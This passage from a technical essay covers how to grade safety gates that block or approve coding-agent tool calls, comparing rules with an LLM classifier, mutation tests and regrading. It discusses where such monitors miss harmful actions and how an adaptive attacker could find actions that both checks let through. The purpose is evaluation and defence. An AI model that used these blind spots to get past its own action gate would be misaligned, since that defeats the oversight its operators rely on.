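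### Comparing the rules with the classifier

The fairest comparison runs both on the same actions, so that a hard sample affects both equally. The exact McNemar test is designed for this. *Text2NGAC* (2026) uses it to compare ways of extracting access rules from written policies. It ignores actions that both methods get right or both get wrong, and asks whether the remaining ones favour one method more than a fair coin would. The company's 58 disagreements might divide like this:

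| Actions | Only the rules wrong | Only the classifier wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 24 | 4 | 0.0002 |
| Harmless | 4 | 26 | 0.00006 |
| All | 28 | 30 | 0.90 |

A p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if both methods were equally good. The results over all actions show no sign of a difference. Looking at harmful and harmless actions separately shows that the rules let more harmful actions through and interrupt fewer harmless ones. The company has to decide whether that is a good trade.

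Grading the whole gate raises another problem, because the fallback can send an action to a person. In the company's log, the classifier sent 200 harmful and 200 harmless actions for review, and the result depends heavily on how these count:

| A review counts as | Harmful actions missed, of 1,200 | Harmless actions stopped, of 8,800 |
|---|---|---|
| A block | 470 (39%) | 228 (2.6%) |
| An allow | 670 (56%) | 28 (0.3%) |

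Neither row describes what happens when people answer the prompts. If they approve 40% of the harmful actions they are asked about, 550 harmful actions run, or 46% of the total. The FDA suggests reporting unclear test results both ways, counted as positive and then as negative, which would also suit a gate. In Yang's tests of combined gates, switching from one way of counting to the other reversed five conclusions.

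### A worked example: 28 rules and a sealed test set

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, November 2026) follows much of this protocol. It tests the policy engine of Agent Approve, where Beno works. The engine's rules are English descriptions of actions, such as "permanently deletes data". A decision model, which outputs a probability for each question and no text, determines whether each rule applies, and ordinary code combines the answers into a verdict. The results therefore don't measure how well coded rules perform, but the test design would work for them.

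The data consists of 2,643 synthetic tool calls in 106 families, each built around one scenario. Every family includes harmful actions, harmless ones that resemble them (such as dry runs), and some that nobody could decide from the call alone. GPT-6 wrote the cases and labelled them against 28 rules. Claude Opus 5.5 then labelled every case again under a written rulebook without seeing the first labels. The two models agreed on 99.9% of individual labels, but agreed on every label in only 96.6% of cases.

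Beno kept families whole, with 62 for development and 44 for the test, and sealed the test set with a hash before running any model on it. He also fixed the probability threshold at 0.5 in advance. The main comparison was between one-sentence definitions of the rules and the same definitions with added examples and counterexamples. These are the results for Jev 1.14, the model that the company chose for its product:

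| Measure | Definitions only | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards detected, counted per rule | 89.3% | 98.2% |
| False alarms, counted per rule | 2.49% | 0.83% |
| Harmless actions interrupted | 77 of 252 (30.6%) | 12 of 252 (4.8%) |

The last row is the most useful. A false-alarm rate of 2.49% per rule can still lead to frequent interruptions, because the engine checks each action against 23 rules that can block or prompt, and a false alarm from any of them interrupts the user. False alarms from coded block rules add up in the same way, so the gate can perform poorly even when each rule scores well.

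Better wording raised detection on all 23 models compared, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. When Beno replaced command and tool names with descriptions of what they do, detection on the ten strongest models changed by half a point or less, so these models were not simply matching the commands named in the examples. The same change lowered detection on six weaker models by 2 to 10 points.

Beno estimated uncertainty by resampling whole families of actions, which gave a range of 13.2 to 40.8 points for the fall in Jev's interruptions. Treating the 252 actions as unrelated would have made the range less than half as wide.

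The study has some weaknesses, which Beno mostly acknowledges. Models produced both the cases and the labels, and the same two models wrote the added examples with access to the rulebook. The longer rule texts therefore state boundaries the labels already followed, and some "misses" under the short definitions may be reasonable readings of them. Beno also reused the test set after seeing results. He then built 16 new families, on which Jev's detection rose from 84.6% to 95.6% and its interruptions fell from 15 to 4 of 60 harmless actions. The improvement held up, but detection was lower than on the original test set, so the first result may have been slightly inflated. The follow-up reported here had already used the new families in an earlier comparison, so they weren't entirely fresh either.

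### Mutation tests

A good grade is worth little if the test actions would not reveal a broken rule. Mutation testing checks this by deliberately breaking the rules one change at a time. Each broken version is called a mutant, and the tests catch it if at least one result changes. Some mutants for the company's rules would be:

| Change | Test action that should reveal it |
|---|---|
| Remove "git tracks the file" from the rule that allows edits | An edit to an untracked settings file |
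| Treat unknown targets as inside the project | `rm -rf "$OUT"` |
| Remove the rule that blocks force-pushes to main | A force-push to main |

The third mutant is easy to miss because, without the rule, the push goes to the classifier, which will probably block it too, leaving the final verdict unchanged. The test therefore has to record which rule decided. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly stores a minimal counterexample and an expected reason for rejection with each mutant.

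Ordinary tests tend to miss lost restrictions. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) made 1,084 mutants of ten systems in which several agents share tools and pass tasks to one another. In 177 of the mutants, an agent could make a call that the original system forbade. Three ordinary kinds of test suite caught only 40% to 56% of these, and only 19% to 28% when the mutation deleted a restriction. The tests gave agents their normal jobs, and agents seldom try a forbidden action unprompted. A suite that covered every forbidden combination caught all of these mutants, but this was guaranteed because the same suite defined which mutants counted as catchable. A held-out set for grading rules therefore needs at least one action that each block rule must stop and at least one that narrowly fails each allow rule.

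Unwanted permissions can be just as hard to detect. *Text2NGAC* tested its checks by adding permissions that the written policy did not contain. The checks caught none of them on two of the four datasets, because the tests came from sentences in the policy and no sentence mentioned the extra permission. Requiring every permission to name its source sentence raised detection to 100%, but the added permissions had no source listed, and one with a false source might still pass. The requirement is still useful for extracted rules. Each rule could list the logged actions that support it, and a program could reject any rule whose list is empty or doesn't match.

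Mutation tests cover only the faults that someone thought of. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that its checks rejected all 24 mutants, but states that this result applies only to the kinds of fault it lists. A coded rule needs only one run per test, so a team can test thousands of mutants in minutes. Kahani and Bagherzadeh, by contrast, had to run each test three times because their agents behaved differently from run to run.

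### When to grade again

A grade applies to particular versions of the rules, the parser, the tools and the classifier. Different changes make different parts of it out of date:

| Change | What to grade again |
|---|---|
| New classifier | Fidelity, the fallback, and the comparison between rules and classifier |
| New parser or predicate | Everything, starting from the original action text |
| New tools or projects | Coverage and correctness, on fresh actions |
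| Edited rule | Past failures first, then fresh actions |

A new classifier doesn't change the rules' verdicts on old actions, so their correctness on those actions stays the same. The log should keep each action's original text as well as its predicate values, because a new parser can change the verdict on any action.

The classifier can also change without an announcement. In Yang's study, 50 of 112 batches meant for Claude Opus 5 came back from Claude Opus 4.8, and for 36 of them the only sign was the model name recorded with each answer. Versions can differ a lot. In these tests, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of 560 harmful actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 but raised far more false alarms. Beno found that detection can change even within the same version, by 2.5 to 3.8 points on two models when identical requests were sent two weeks apart. In *Text2NGAC*, a vendor's update to one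 model cut its accuracy on one dataset from 80.8% to 58.5% but raised it slightly on another. A team should log the model version with every verdict and discard any test run that mixes versions.

Regression tests catch old mistakes that return. The company can keep every action that once exposed a fault, with its correct verdict, and run the collection after each change to the rules. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies regression testing to whole agents, and mutates their prompts, tools, models and context to check whether the tests detect the changes. Once a team has used a held-out failure to repair a rule, that action belongs in the regression collection and cannot count towards a final grade again. Each new grade therefore needs newly labelled actions. Running a changed rule set in shadow mode, as Meta does with its data rules, is a good way to collect them.

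### What a fixed test cannot show about an attacker

An error rate of 1% on recorded actions means that the rules are wrong on about one in a hundred actions like those in the test. It doesn't measure an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker can adapt to the rules and recorded actions can't. An attacker can learn or guess what the rules permit, and can keep looking until they find the one harmful action they need. So 299 clean matches are evidence about ordinary traffic but provide almost none about deliberate evasion.

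Rules and judges were nearly independent in Yang's tests, but this result has the same limit, since an attacker could aim for the actions that both miss. Beno also makes no claim about resistance to attack, because the planted instructions in his test set don't change in response to the gate.

Some of the missing evidence can come from other checks. If there are few predicates, a program can list every combination that the allow rules accept, and a reviewer can look for ones that should never pass. This covers combinations that don't appear in the logs, but it assumes the predicates are computed correctly. Testers who know the rules can also check that assumption by trying to get past them in an isolated environment. The report should list their results separately, with the time they spent and what they knew about the gate, because failing to find a way through in two days doesn't show that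 a longer attempt would fail.
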